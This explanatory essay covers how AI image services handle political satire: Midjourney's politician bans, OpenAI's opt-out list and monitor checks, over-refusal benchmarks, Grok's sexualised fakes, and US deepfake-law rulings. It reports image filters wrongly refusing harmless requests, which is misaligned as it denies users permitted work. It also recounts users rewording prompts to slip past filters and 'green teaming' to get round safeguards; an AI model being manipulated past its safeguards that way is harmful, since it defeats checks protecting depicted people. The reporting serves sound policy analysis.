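The drag pictures came from an Instagram account called Rupublicans, a pun on the name of the drag performer RuPaul. A couple, Craig and Stephen, started it at the end of March 2023. They turned Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, into "Rhonda Santy", a drag queen in a library, with a caption about banning books. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘RuPublicans,’ an Instagram account that reimagines GOP leaders as drag queens* (2023) reports that Republican legislators in 14 states had introduced at least 26 bills against drag events that session, and that one in Tennessee had become law.

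The couple told The Daily Dot that they wanted to "capture the hypocrisy of the GOP". The account had 125,000 followers after about two weeks. Unlike Higgins, they meant their pictures as criticism, and the wigs, stage names and captions made the joke clear. Xtra Magazine's *AI art like the ‘RuPublicans’ is part of a long lineage* reports that they asked journalists to withhold their surnames because they feared for their safety.

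### OpenAI's ban on public figures

OpenAI's rules at the time did not allow Craig and Stephen to make the account with its image model. Stapleton, Taylor and colleagues compared the two companies' policies in *Seeing Seeds Beyond Weeds* (2023). OpenAI banned "images of public figures" to respect the rights of others. It also banned harassment, which it defined to include "mocking" an individual. Either rule would have excluded Rhonda Santy, and the second would exclude most political cartoons.

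Stapleton and colleagues use the account as an example of "green teaming", which means getting round a model's filter for a purpose that benefits someone. The name plays on red teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model so that its maker can tighten the filters. In another of their examples, they got ChatGPT to play a suicidal person so that volunteers could practise offering support. The Rupublicans case fits the term loosely, because the couple used Midjourney, a service with different rules, and did not have to trick it.

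The term rests on the argument that harm depends on who uses a picture, against whom and in what setting. A filter that judges content alone will therefore block some good uses along with the bad. Stapleton and colleagues argue that even a ban on images of all public figures favors politicians, because it blocks ridicule. Politicians can pass laws against drag performers, who have little besides ridicule to use in return.

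That is a good objection to a total ban, but it is hard to turn into a rule. The conservative advertisement that put James Talarico in a dress also mocked a politician's position on LGBTQ issues. A company that allowed Rhonda Santy and refused the Talarico video would have to decide which side was oppressing the other, and many of its customers would disagree. The company could more easily allow both and require that neither pass for a real recording. As another option, Stapleton and colleagues suggest licensing versions of a model with different filters, including one for satirists that permits public figures.

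They also conclude that Midjourney's policy permitted the account, which is debatable. The policy banned images that people might view as "disturbing, or in some way derogatory to a community", and a moderator could have applied those words to almost any sharp caricature.

### Why Midjourney protected Xi Jinping

Stanley-Becker and Harwell's *Trump, the Pope and Yoda* reported that Midjourney let users depict Joe Biden, Vladimir Putin and other world leaders, but not Xi Jinping. For PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2023), journalists asked for a realistic portrait of Biden among Disney characters and got one. The same prompt with "President Xi" produced a notice that the phrase was banned and a warning that users who got round the filter could lose their access. Some users still got round it by rearranging their prompts.

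David Holz, Midjourney's founder, explained the rule to users on Discord in 2022. He wanted to "minimize drama", and wrote that political satire in China was "pretty not-okay" and would at some point "endanger people in china from using the service". This could mean that users in China might get into trouble with the police, or only that they might lose access to Midjourney. Holz also called Chinese people's ability to use the technology "more important than your ability to generate satire", which supports the second reading. According to Fox News, Midjourney did not block Xi from the start, and Holz said abuse by users had prompted the ban.

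Sarah McLaughlin of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free-speech group, replied in Techdirt's *Midjourney CEO Says ‘Political Satire In China Is Pretty Not Okay’*. She pointed out that the rule also silenced users outside China, including in the United States, which in effect extended Chinese censorship to people who had never lived under it. In 2020 the video-call company Zoom had closed online memorials for the Tiananmen Square massacre held by users in Hong Kong and the United States. After criticism, it promised to stop applying Chinese law outside mainland China. McLaughlin also thought Holz was being paternalistic. In late 2022, protesters across China had held up blank sheets of paper to represent what they were forbidden to say, and some might have liked to use Midjourney to mock Xi.

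Holz's concern had some basis. The abductions in Kenya show what can happen to people who post AI pictures of a president, and most Midjourney users worked in public Discord channels, where a user in China would have been surrounded by other people's jokes about Xi. But the rule was much broader than the danger required, since Midjourney could have warned users in China or tried to block such prompts only there. The same reasoning would have justified banning images of Putin, whose government imprisons critics too, yet Midjourney let users depict him. Access to the Chinese market explains the difference better than users' safety does, although Holz did not give market access as his reason.

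### The block on Biden and Trump

In March 2024 Midjourney extended its block to images of both main candidates for the American presidency. Holz told several hundred users that it was time to "put some foots down on election-related stuff for a bit" (O'Brien, 2024, *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms*). Associated Press journalists asked for an image of Trump and Biden shaking hands at the beach and received a banned-prompt warning, then an "abuse alert" when they tried again. A few days earlier, users could still generate a picture of Biden eating ice cream or Trump in a tiny electric car.

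Holz said he didn't care much about political speech and didn't want to spend all his time policing it. Midjourney listed 11 employees on its website and had more than 19 million members on Discord, so it could hardly have reviewed political jokes one by one. In *Midjourney quiets down politics*, Nover called the block "the easy way out".

The company was also under pressure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had just tested four image services with prompts for election disinformation. The group got misleading pictures in 41 per cent of attempts overall and 65 per cent with Midjourney. Examples included Biden ill in a hospital bed and Trump in a jail cell. The test counted a service as failing whenever it made the requested picture, although Higgins had used Trump in jail as a joke. The results therefore show how often someone trying to deceive could get such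 pictures, some of which a satirist might also want.

The block did not work well even against deception. In June the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) reported that Midjourney still produced misleading images of the two men in half of the center's tests. The group was looking for weaknesses, so ordinary users would probably have succeeded less often. Even so, the block often failed to stop people determined to deceive, while giving warnings to people who typed an innocent joke. Holz told users that anyone who really wanted deepfakes would find other tools, which they could adapt to particular people. Open-weight models allow this kind of adaptation.

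Midjourney called the block temporary. Its current *Community Guidelines* name no individual politician, so readers can't tell from them whether the filters for Xi, Biden or Trump remain. The guidelines forbid "offensive or inflammatory images of celebrities or public figures", pictures that could be used to harass or defame a real person, and pictures that deceive. They also forbid images for political campaigns or attempts to influence an election. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, found the ban on political campaigning still in place on 11 September 2026.

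It is hard to say whether these rules would allow Rhonda Santy today. Her makers wanted to change minds about Republican politicians, and many Republicans would find her inflammatory. Their later work, such as the billboards about the governor of Texas covered in The Advocate's *‘RuPublicans’ Parody Account Targets Greg Abbott in Texas Billboard Ad Campaign*, comes even closer to campaigning. According to the guidelines, a request may be forbidden even if the software lets it through. Midjourney also reserves the right to punish breaches of the rules' "spirit", and tells users that its decision-making "is not a democracy".

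### Testing three services with the news

The best evidence on what services did during the 2024 campaign comes from Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*. Earlier testers had mostly written their own prompts about election fraud and similar subjects. Greene and colleagues started from the news instead:

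1. They gathered headlines from 31 news sites, some reliable and some not, between May and July 2024.
2. They drew 25 headlines for each of eight politicians, including Trump, Harris and Biden. For three less famous politicians they filled gaps by putting the politician's name into headlines about Trump or Harris.
3. GPT-4o rewrote each headline as a request for a photograph, and then rephrased the request, which made 400 prompts in all.
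4. They sent all 400 to OpenAI, Stability AI and a smaller service called StarryAI every week for 18 weeks, from August to the end of November.

Each service therefore received 7,200 requests. OpenAI blocked 17 per cent of them, Stability AI blocked 15 per cent, and StarryAI blocked none.

OpenAI and Stability AI had similar totals but behaved very differently. Stability AI blocked almost nothing until late October, when its weekly block rate jumped to about 64 per cent. The rate stayed high until two weeks after the election and then fell. During that period the service refused 96 per cent of requests for people on the presidential tickets and about a third of those for the other politicians. Greene and colleagues found no clear change in its published policy that would explain this.

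OpenAI usually blocked between 15 and 20 per cent of requests each week. Its software rewrote the accepted prompts before passing them to the image model, and only about 1 per cent of the rewritten prompts still contained a politician's name. A request for Tim Walz on the campaign trail became one for "a Caucasian male politician". By a standard mathematical measure of meaning, the rewritten prompts stayed very close to the originals, with an average similarity that never fell below 0.92 out of 1. But removing the name matters for satire, because a picture of an unknown politician asleep on a pile of money doesn't criticise anyone in particular.

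The individual decisions were also inconsistent. Only three of the 400 prompts were blocked by the same service in every week of the study. When OpenAI blocked one version of a prompt, it blocked the reworded version 25 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for Stability AI. The two companies rarely blocked the same prompt in the same week, partly because OpenAI rewrote prompts, so the two image models received different wording.

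This inconsistency hurts casual users more than determined ones. Someone making a joke about the day's news may give up after a refusal, while someone planning a hoax can reword the prompt, wait a week or move to StarryAI. When a service changes its rules without notice, users also can't learn what it allows.

The audit is limited evidence about satire because every prompt asked for "a photograph" rather than a cartoon. One of the three prompts that ran into a block every week asked for Harris staging a coup against Biden. A service might reasonably refuse a realistic picture of that scene and still accept a drawing of it. Greene and colleagues also used the companies' developer interfaces (APIs), and a public chat page may apply different filters.

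### OpenAI's opt-out list

OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates in the month before the 2024 election, according to company figures cited by Greene and colleagues. It changed its policy on 25 March 2025, when its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) introduced a new image generator for ChatGPT. Willison's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* quotes the addendum's passage on public figures, in which OpenAI said it would no longer try to prevent every picture of them and named "satirical and political speech" among the uses this might allow. The company still aimed to block violent, hateful and erotic material, along with realistic pictures of underage public figures. Adults could opt out of being depicted.

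Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behavior, defended the change that week in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), arguing that AI company employees should not be "the arbiters" of what other people may create. She says broad bans feel safe to the people who write them because those people can picture the worst misuse in detail but never see the jokes and ideas that a ban prevents. She recalls colleagues asking whether the world needed better meme tools if people could use memes to hurt others. She considers the question unfair because it required people to justify small everyday pleasures against hypothetical disasters.

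For public figures, Jang preferred to let people decide for themselves rather than have OpenAI decide who was "important enough" to protect. She admitted that the lines between news, satire and the interests of the person shown can blur.

BGR's *ChatGPT celebrity deepfakes are going viral* (2025) objected that nobody knew where the opt-out list was or how to join it, and that OpenAI should have announced it before the launch. This criticism is fair, because an opt-out only protects people who have heard of it, and users had already begun making pictures of celebrities. BGR also argued that satire had nothing to do with the change, because people who could draw cartoons had never needed ChatGPT. This argument is much weaker because it ignores people who cannot draw, including many who have used these tools for political jokes. BGR's distinction between cartoons, which viewers understand, and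 fakes that look like photographs is more convincing.

Another weakness of the list is that it lets the person being mocked decide, which matters more for satire than for celebrity gossip. An actor who opts out protects their own face, but a president who opts out also stops millions of citizens from using the service to criticise the government. Ruto's officials would presumably have welcomed such a list. The old ban protected all politicians equally, whereas an opt-out lets thin-skinned politicians get more protection than the rest. OpenAI could reduce the problem by letting elected leaders opt out of realistic pictures but not of obvious caricatures.

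OpenAI may have had motives besides principle. The Decoder suggested that it was under pressure from competitors with looser rules, such as Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok.

### The checks in ChatGPT Images 2.5

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5 on 8 September 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Images gets faster, with sharper details and more refined edits* (2026). With fewer people banned by name, more depends on software that judges each request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes checks at three stages:

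1. Before generation, a language model reads the request and refuses it if it seems to break the rules. The image model never receives it.
2. When a request reaches the image system, a second model, called a monitor, examines the text together with any pictures the user has uploaded. It can stop the process there.
3. After generation, the monitor inspects the finished picture and can withhold it from the user.

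The second stage checks text and pictures together because each can be harmless alone. For example, a news photograph of a woman under arrest, combined with the request "make her cry," would produce something like the White House's altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong.

The third stage is useful because a mild prompt can produce a picture that breaks the rules. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test of the previous version using prompts designed to break the rules, in which the standard mode made 685 violating pictures. The check on prompts would have caught 77 per cent of them, the check on images 87 per cent, and the two together 96 per cent, leaving 27 pictures.

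The older card also describes a gentler method than refusal. In its "thinking" mode, the 2.0 system learned to turn forbidden requests into acceptable ones, and it produced violating pictures in 6.7 per cent of cases instead of 22 per cent. This is safer, and users may prefer it to an error message. But a user who asks for a savage caricature could receive a polite portrait, and a count of refusals would not include that case.

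The newer card has a row for political images comparing the two models in the 2.5 release, Sunburst and its alternative, Flare, with the previous version.

| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Violating picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5, Sunburst | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Images 2.5, Flare | 90.8% | 8.5% | 0.71% |
| Images 2.0 | 89.4% | 9.6% | 1.06% |

OpenAI marks the difference between Sunburst's failure rate and the older model's as not significant, although Sunburst's is about a third as high. The percentages in the table fit a set of 282 prompts, with one failure for Sunburst, two for Flare and three for the older model. OpenAI used an exact McNemar test, which ignores prompts on which both models had the same outcome and checks whether one model did better on the rest more often than chance would explain. If those counts are right, the best case for Sunburst is that its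 one failure was also a failure for the older model. The two models would then differ on only two prompts, both in Sunburst's favour. Two coin tosses land the same way half the time, so the result is far from the usual 5 per cent threshold.

The rates are also weak evidence of how often violations occur in daily use. OpenAI wrote the prompts to provoke violations, so ordinary users would trigger far fewer. But the test set was fixed, and people outside the company keep finding new ways around the safeguards. After the release of Images 2.0, a journalist used it to make fake images of world leaders having medical emergencies and American politicians wearing Nazi paraphernalia, according to the journalist's account in the AI Incident Database.

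### Jokes that the filters refuse

A low failure rate is good news only if the filter also lets legitimate pictures through, because a filter that blocked every request would show no violating pictures. The 2.5 card gives no rate for wrongly refused satire, so readers cannot tell from it how easily a user can mock a president.

A footnote on the card's "Other" category gives some reason for concern. The category covers things that OpenAI says "should be protected against", including religious figures and "religious satire", alongside jailbreak attempts and compromising fakes of real people. OpenAI does not define religious satire and may mean only the hateful kind. Read literally, the phrase would cover a cartoon of a bishop hiding stolen money. It could also cover a response to Trump's picture of himself as Jesus, which a satirist can hardly mock without using a religious figure. In 2025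 the company had named satire as a benefit of looser rules.

*SafeVision* (2025), a proposal for image-screening software, defines a broad restricted political category that includes politicians, protests, posters, graffiti and political memes. A service that applied the whole category would block both a forged news photograph and a cartoon of a sleeping minister.

Companies could measure how often their image services wrongly refuse harmless requests. For *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to help write 4,600 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and collected 1,785 harmful ones for comparison. They tested most of the services on 200 harmless prompts from each of nine categories, and ChatGPT's web version of DALL-E 3 on half as many. The web version refused 52 per cent of its harmless prompts. The same model refused only 18.5 per cent through OpenAI's developer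 API, which suggests that the company had set stricter filters for the general public. Stable Diffusion 3.5, an open-weight model, refused 2 per cent.

Services that blocked more harmful prompts tended to refuse more harmless ones too, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 (1 would mean the two always rose together). But the filters apparently also reacted to the wrong features of requests. Two services refused more of the harmless prompts about crime than of the harmful ones. One harmless prompt, for a video game scene about planning heroin routes, failed, while a matching request for a realistic scene of smugglers with a map succeeded.

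These rates are higher than ordinary users would see, because Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model had tended to refuse. The models are also old now, and none of the nine categories is satire, but the method would suit satire well. A company could collect several hundred political cartoons published in newspapers, describe each one in a prompt, and report how many its service refuses. It could then publish that figure beside the failure rate, so that readers could see how much satire a safer filter blocks.

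### Sexualised images on Grok

Image services should refuse to make some pictures of politicians, even if users call them jokes. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied how often people on X used Grok to make sexualised pictures of real people without consent. Making and sharing such a picture used to require finding a suitable tool, uploading a photograph, generating the fake in private and then publishing it somewhere. On X, a user can reply to someone's photograph with an instruction to Grok, and the result appears publicly in the same thread.

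The researchers collected about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them, and 50,041 could still be analysed. A vision model flagged 2,643 as sexualised, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 per cent of those analysed. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Excluding these cases, the rate is 2.94 per cent.

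One person did the final review, so some borderline cases could have been classified differently. The nine most active users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, though 839 people made at least one such request. All the data come from after X restricted image editing in January 2026, following an outcry over sexualised pictures of women and children. The figure therefore does not describe Grok at its worst, and the study cannot show whether the restrictions helped, though they clearly did not end the practice.

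About 81 per cent of the targets appeared to be women or girls. Politicians made up 5.3 per cent (97 entries), far fewer than celebrities, online creators or private individuals. Trump was the most frequently named politician, in 20 conversations. The software identified people's roles with only 52 per cent accuracy, so the shares by role are rough.

It is hard to see what a sexualised picture of a politician has to do with her conduct if it would be just as effective with any other woman's face. Most requests in the Grok study were for more revealing clothes, fewer clothes or a suggestive pose, and the same requests would work on a senator, a singer or a neighbour. A user might still defend such a picture as ridicule that politicians have to put up with, and some cases are close. One user had Grok put Trump in a gothic bunny costume, which other people might see as ordinary mockery of a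 powerful man. The Rupublicans pictures also put male politicians in women's clothes, but they mocked what the politicians had done, since the drag referred to their laws against drag, and they did not need to expose anyone's body.

Sexualised fakes also do a different kind of harm. They can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows they are fake, and a reply only draws more attention to them. The usual defences of satire, that nobody would believe the picture and that its target is a public person who can answer back, therefore do not help. Fontana and colleagues cite interviews with 75 people about sexual images made or shared without consent, which found isolation and lasting damage to victims' relationships, harms that a label or a parody account name would not have prevented.

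A rule against sexualised pictures of real people therefore restricts political satire very little. A cartoonist who objects to a minister's budget can still show the minister asleep on the money. Midjourney already promises "especially strict action" against people who use its editing tool for sexualised pictures of real people. The rule is hard to enforce because many of the requests on Grok contained no sexual words. Some users supplied a photograph of a person and another of a costume, and asked Grok to combine them. A filter has to check both pictures and the instruction together, as OpenAI says its monitor does, without classifying satire such as the image of Indonesian presidents kissing as pornography.

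## California and Hawaii laws against deceptive election images

A company such as OpenAI may refuse to depict a politician for almost any reason, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech only from the government. US states have much less freedom to restrict such images. Several have tried, with mixed results in court.

| Law | Whom it targets | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
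| California AB 2839 | People who post deceptive election media | A judge barred the state from enforcing it against the plaintiffs, August 2025 |
| California AB 2655 | Large online platforms | The same judge blocked it, August 2025; the state has appealed |
| Hawaii Act 191 | People who distribute deceptive political advertisements | A judge struck it down, January 2026 |
| Minnesota's 2023 law | People who share election deepfakes | Still in force |

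### The Harris parody

On 26 July 2024, five days after Joe Biden left the presidential race, Christopher Kohls, who makes conservative political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris. It mixed real clips of her speeches with an AI copy of her voice describing her as "the ultimate diversity hire" and "a deep state puppet". Kohls put the word "parody" in the title, but Elon Musk reposted the video on X the same day without saying it was a parody, and it got more than 100 million views. Two days later California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wrote that it "should be illegal" and promised to sign a bill within weeks.

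California legislators were already working on the laws before the video appeared, but it sped them up. They had introduced AB 2655 in February 2024, according to *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026). Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal group, wrote the brief for some of the people and companies that later sued. The video may also have made the companion law, AB 2839, stricter on satire. *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case history by Kohls's own lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, says that legislators worked with Newsom's office to replace an exception for satire with a labelling requirement.

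Newsom signed both bills on 17 September 2024, and Kohls sued within minutes. The satirical website the Babylon Bee, X, the video platform Rumble and the California lawyer Kelly Chang Rickert also sued. Rickert said that AB 2655 had stopped her from reposting the Harris video and from posting AI images of Donald Trump running from the police. If so, the law had a chilling effect on her even though it placed its duties on platforms rather than users.

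### What AB 2839 prohibited

AB 2839 applied to "materially deceptive" content, meaning digitally created or altered media that "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". A deepfake of a politician broke the law if it met three further conditions:

1. It showed a candidate doing or saying something that the candidate had not done or said, and was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. The law also covered false depictions of officials and voting equipment that were likely to undermine confidence in a result.
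2. The person distributed it knowingly and with malice, which in American law means knowing that something is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is true.
3. The person distributed it in the 120 days before an election. For election officials and voting equipment, the period ran until 60 days afterwards.

Candidates and election officials could sue, and so could anyone who had seen the content.

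Satire and parody were exempt only if they carried a notice that the media "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". The law also set a minimum size for the lettering, so large that in many videos the notice would have filled the whole screen.

### California's defence of the law

The California Attorney General's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025) first argued that the law left most satire alone, with or without a label. The state said no reasonable person would believe a video of Trump as Superman or a *Saturday Night Live* comedy sketch, so neither would count as materially deceptive. Courts already use a similar test in defamation cases. In *Farah v. Esquire Magazine* (2013), an appeals court held that satire is not defamation if a reasonable reader would have understood it, even if a few readers were fooled.

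To show the harm it wanted to prevent, the state then described a January 2024 call in which an AI copy of Biden's voice urged thousands of New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. Legislators feared fake images of a candidate taking a bribe, or a fake recording of an election official admitting that voting machines were insecure. The state noted that the Constitution does not protect every lie, since people can be sued for defamation and prosecuted for fraud. In *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Wasden* (2018), the federal appeals court that oversees California had upheld parts of an Idaho law against lying to get farm records or a farm job. It reasoned that a state may punish a lie that causes a legally recognised harm or brings the liar a material gain, and a candidate who wins votes with a fake video arguably gains something too.

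California also argued that no less restrictive measure would work. Its expert described political deepfakes as "sticky", meaning they keep influencing people who know they are fake. They can spread faster than corrections, and through private groups that officials cannot see. A voter fooled the day before an election may not learn the truth before voting.

The argument about timing is hard to rebut because nobody can rerun an election after a successful hoax. There is weaker evidence that deceptive images stick in viewers' minds. In the parallel case over AB 2655, California's own expert conceded that research on how political deepfakes affect viewers is limited. The opposing expert reported that deepfakes' effects on beliefs and attitudes are small or statistically insignificant compared with those of false text.

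### The ruling on AB 2839

On 29 August 2025, Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled against the state in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). The defendant, Rob Bonta, is California's attorney general.

Mendez first found that AB 2839 was content-based because it applied to media about candidates, officials and voting. California accepted this. Under *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a law is content-based if it applies to speech because of its topic. The town in that case had set stricter limits on a church's direction signs than on political signs.

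He also found that the law discriminated by viewpoint, which courts treat as worse, because it punished fakes that could harm a candidate but not fakes that could help one. He relied on *Iancu v. Brunetti* (2019), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on registering "immoral" or "scandalous" trademarks because it favoured some ideas over others. California could have replied that the law referred to harm to "a candidate", and that a flattering fake of one candidate might harm a rival's chances. But that reply would not have covered the rules on voting, which banned fakes that lowered people's trust in an election and allowed fakes that raised it.

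California had compared the law to those on defamation and fraud, but Mendez found that it went much further. Fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and suffered for it, but AB 2839 required only that harm was "reasonably likely". Defamation law lets the injured person sue, whereas AB 2839 let almost any viewer sue, which could encourage malicious lawsuits. An intention to deceive was not enough by itself to justify restricting speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court had ruled in favour of a man who falsely claimed to have won the Medal of Honor, because even a deliberate lie has some constitutional protection.

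The law therefore had to survive strict scrutiny, the hardest test in American free-speech law. The state must show that it has a compelling interest and has chosen the least restrictive way to serve it. California met the first requirement, as Mendez accepted that political deepfakes threaten the integrity of elections and cited the fake Biden call.

California failed the second part. Under *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), a case about protest-free zones around abortion clinics, a state must show that less restrictive methods would fail, not merely that its own method is easier. Mendez noted that people could already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy and copyright infringement. California could also have written a narrower law, paid for public education or relied on fact-checking. The plaintiffs' expert cited Community Notes, which lets X users attach corrections to posts, as a system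 that already worked on a large scale.

That probably overstated how well Community Notes works. Amy Kremer left up the AI picture of the girl with the puppy even after users attached a note to it. But the note warned later viewers without silencing anyone. Since California had to prove its case, a stalemate between the experts favoured Kohls.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that judges should weigh a law's lawful uses against its unlawful ones before striking down all of it. California also argued that AB 2839 passed this test because most of its uses would involve real deception. Mendez, again relying on *Iancu*, replied that a law that discriminates by viewpoint does so every time the state applies it.

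### The label and the vague wording

Mendez considered the satire label separately, as compelled speech. California had asked for the milder test that courts apply to campaign-finance disclosures, such as lists of donors. He refused because satire is creative work and the state would be rewriting it. He cited *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Supreme Court ruled against notices that California had required pregnancy centres to display, and a 2019 appeals ruling against a San Francisco health warning that would have covered a fifth of each advertisement for sugary drinks. He wrote that a label that filled the screen "would kill the joke", and it was far more intrusive than the San Francisco warning.

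California then offered to drop the size requirement and keep the label, but Mendez rejected that too. With the main ban gone, the state would have required labels on jokes and on candidates' fakes of themselves, but not on serious hoaxes.

His last objection was that the law was too vague for people to know when they were breaking it. He gave the example of a satirical video in which a candidate calls for open borders. The video might please the candidate's supporters and offend everyone else, so nobody could say in advance whether it was likely to harm the candidate's "electoral prospects". The state had argued that the malice requirement gave people fair warning because they would know that their video was fake, but knowing this would not help them predict how voters would react. The objection is less convincing for the word "reputation", which courts have interpreted in defamation cases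 for centuries.

### How each side's argument fits the Harris video

California's defence depended on a reasonable person being able to recognise parody. The Harris video should have been an easy case, because it showed her boasting about her own incompetence, which politicians rarely do. But in 2024 the state told the court that a voter who saw the video could have concluded that it was real, and at the later hearing its lawyer took no position on whether the law covered it. Mendez reasonably treated this as evidence that the law was vague, since a satirist could hardly be expected to classify a new video if the state's lawyers could not classify the one that had prompted the governor's promise.

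The plaintiffs' position had problems too. Kohls had called his own video a parody, so a label did not necessarily ruin it. His lawyers could object to the size of California's label and to being forced to use it, but they could not argue very convincingly that satire fails once it is labeled. Mendez also reasoned that the law covered the videos because ordinary people had mistaken them for real. But the law's test was what a reasonable person would think, and under the defamation cases California cited, a few fooled viewers would prove little about that.

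Musk's repost gave the state its best argument. The word "parody" was in the title of Kohls's post, which the repost did not include, so people who saw the video through Musk had no explicit notice. A notice in the video itself would have stayed there unless someone cropped it out, as probably happened to the watermarks on the Rafah image. A few small words in a corner throughout the video would have met most of California's concern without weakening the joke much, but the state had required far more.

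### Why AB 2655 fell under Section 230

AB 2655 covered platforms with at least a million users in California. They had to give Californians a way to report deceptive election content, respond to each report within 36 hours, and remove or label content covered by the law within 72 hours. The law exempted satire without requiring a label, but it did not define satire. For the Harris video, reviewers at Rumble or X would have had 36 hours to decide whether Kohls or Newsom had described it correctly. Because a platform could be taken to court for removing too little but faced no penalty under the law for removing too much, a cautious company would have taken the video down.

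Mendez blocked AB 2655 under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. Mendez never decided whether AB 2655 violated the First Amendment. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported the decision on 6 August, before he had given his reasons.

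The main precedent was *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), about a woman whose former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her. The appeals court held that deciding whether to remove content is part of what a publisher does, so she could not sue Yahoo for leaving the profiles up. She could sue over the company's promise to remove them, because a promise creates a separate duty. AB 2655's duties to remove and label content concerned only what platforms publish, not any promise or contract. Mendez also held that the reporting requirement violated another part of Section 230, which protects companies that give users tools for restricting objectionable material.

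On appeal, California argues that a platform need not search for anything until a user reports it. Alliance Defending Freedom replies that the law also required platforms to find and remove "substantially similar" copies of a post they had taken down. This reply is persuasive because a platform cannot find copies without searching for them. Cahill (2026), the law firm that represents X, adds that the state was substituting its own judgement for the platforms'.

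The appeal concerns only AB 2655. California did not appeal the ruling on AB 2839, according to Alliance Defending Freedom. The state filed its opening brief in January 2026 at the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* describes the March replies from X, Rumble, the Babylon Bee and others, who asked the court to keep the law blocked. The appeal appears to be pending. If California wins, the free-speech arguments against AB 2655 will return, because Kohls, Rickert and the Babylon Bee set them aside only while the Section 230 judgment stands.

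### Hawaii's law, and a suit in New Mexico

Hawaii's Act 191 was narrower than California's AB 2839 in that it covered only advertisements supporting or opposing a candidate or ballot question, while AB 2839 covered almost any public message about an election. Act 191 was broader in other respects. It applied from February of each election year until the general election in November, carried criminal as well as civil penalties, and required only "reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate or changing how people voted.

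The law had no exception for satire. A satirist whose work might fool a reasonable viewer could avoid liability only by adding a disclaimer. Its letters had to be at least as large as the largest text in the picture, and in a video it had to stay on screen throughout. Anyone who had altered existing media also had to cite the original.

The Babylon Bee sued, and on 30 January 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's law. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, quotes her reasoning at length in *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*. Much of it follows the California ruling. She reasoned that the law went beyond defamation and fraud because it punished a mere risk of harm, and that its wording left speakers to guess how officials would judge that risk.

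Park's discussion of the alternatives was more damaging to the states' case, because Hawaii's own expert agreed that people with better media literacy are more likely to spot political deepfakes and less likely to believe them. His main reservation was that teaching those skills would cost more than a ban, but Park replied that a state may not restrict speech to save money or effort. Hawaii had also conceded that much of what the law restricted was already defamation, which raised the question of why it needed a new law.

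Limiting a law to advertisements was therefore not enough for it to survive in court. The Harris video would probably have counted as an advertisement under Hawaii's law anyway, because it imitated a campaign film and opposed a candidate.

In August 2026 the Babylon Bee brought a similar challenge in New Mexico. Federal trial judges do not have to follow each other's rulings, so the judge there could reach a different result. But the state will presumably have to answer the same questions about actual harm and less restrictive alternatives, and it will need better evidence than California and Hawaii offered.

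### Why Minnesota's law is still in force

Minnesota made it a crime in 2023 to share AI deepfakes meant to influence an election. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, sued in September 2024, and on 9 February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the law while their case continues. MLex's *Minn. legislator, content creator fail to win deepfake law injunction appeal* (2026) reports that the court found the lower court had not abused its discretion. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the court ruled against Franson because she had waited 16 months after the law passed before asking for urgent relief, which suggested that the matter was not urgent.

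X has had no more success. In July 2025 a judge put its constitutional claims on hold until the appeal by Kohls and Franson was over, but let it argue that Section 230 overrides the law (internetcases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025). By December X had lost an early attempt to win on that argument because it had not shown that the law could harm it, which a plaintiff must do before a court will hear the case (Weld, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*, 2025). According to FindLaw, the judge thought X itself was unlikely to spread deepfakes recklessly. The law penalizes users who post them and does not require the platform to remove anything.

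These decisions were based on a late request and on who was entitled to sue, so they do not show that Minnesota's law is constitutional. A person whom Minnesota prosecuted over a satirical video could easily show harm and could use all the arguments that succeeded in California.

### A forgery charge in New York

Prosecutors in New York City took a different approach. They charged a City Council candidate with forgery, an offence that long predates AI image models, for allegedly using AI to make false endorsements. A court would have to decide whether the candidate made the endorsements and meant to deceive anyone.

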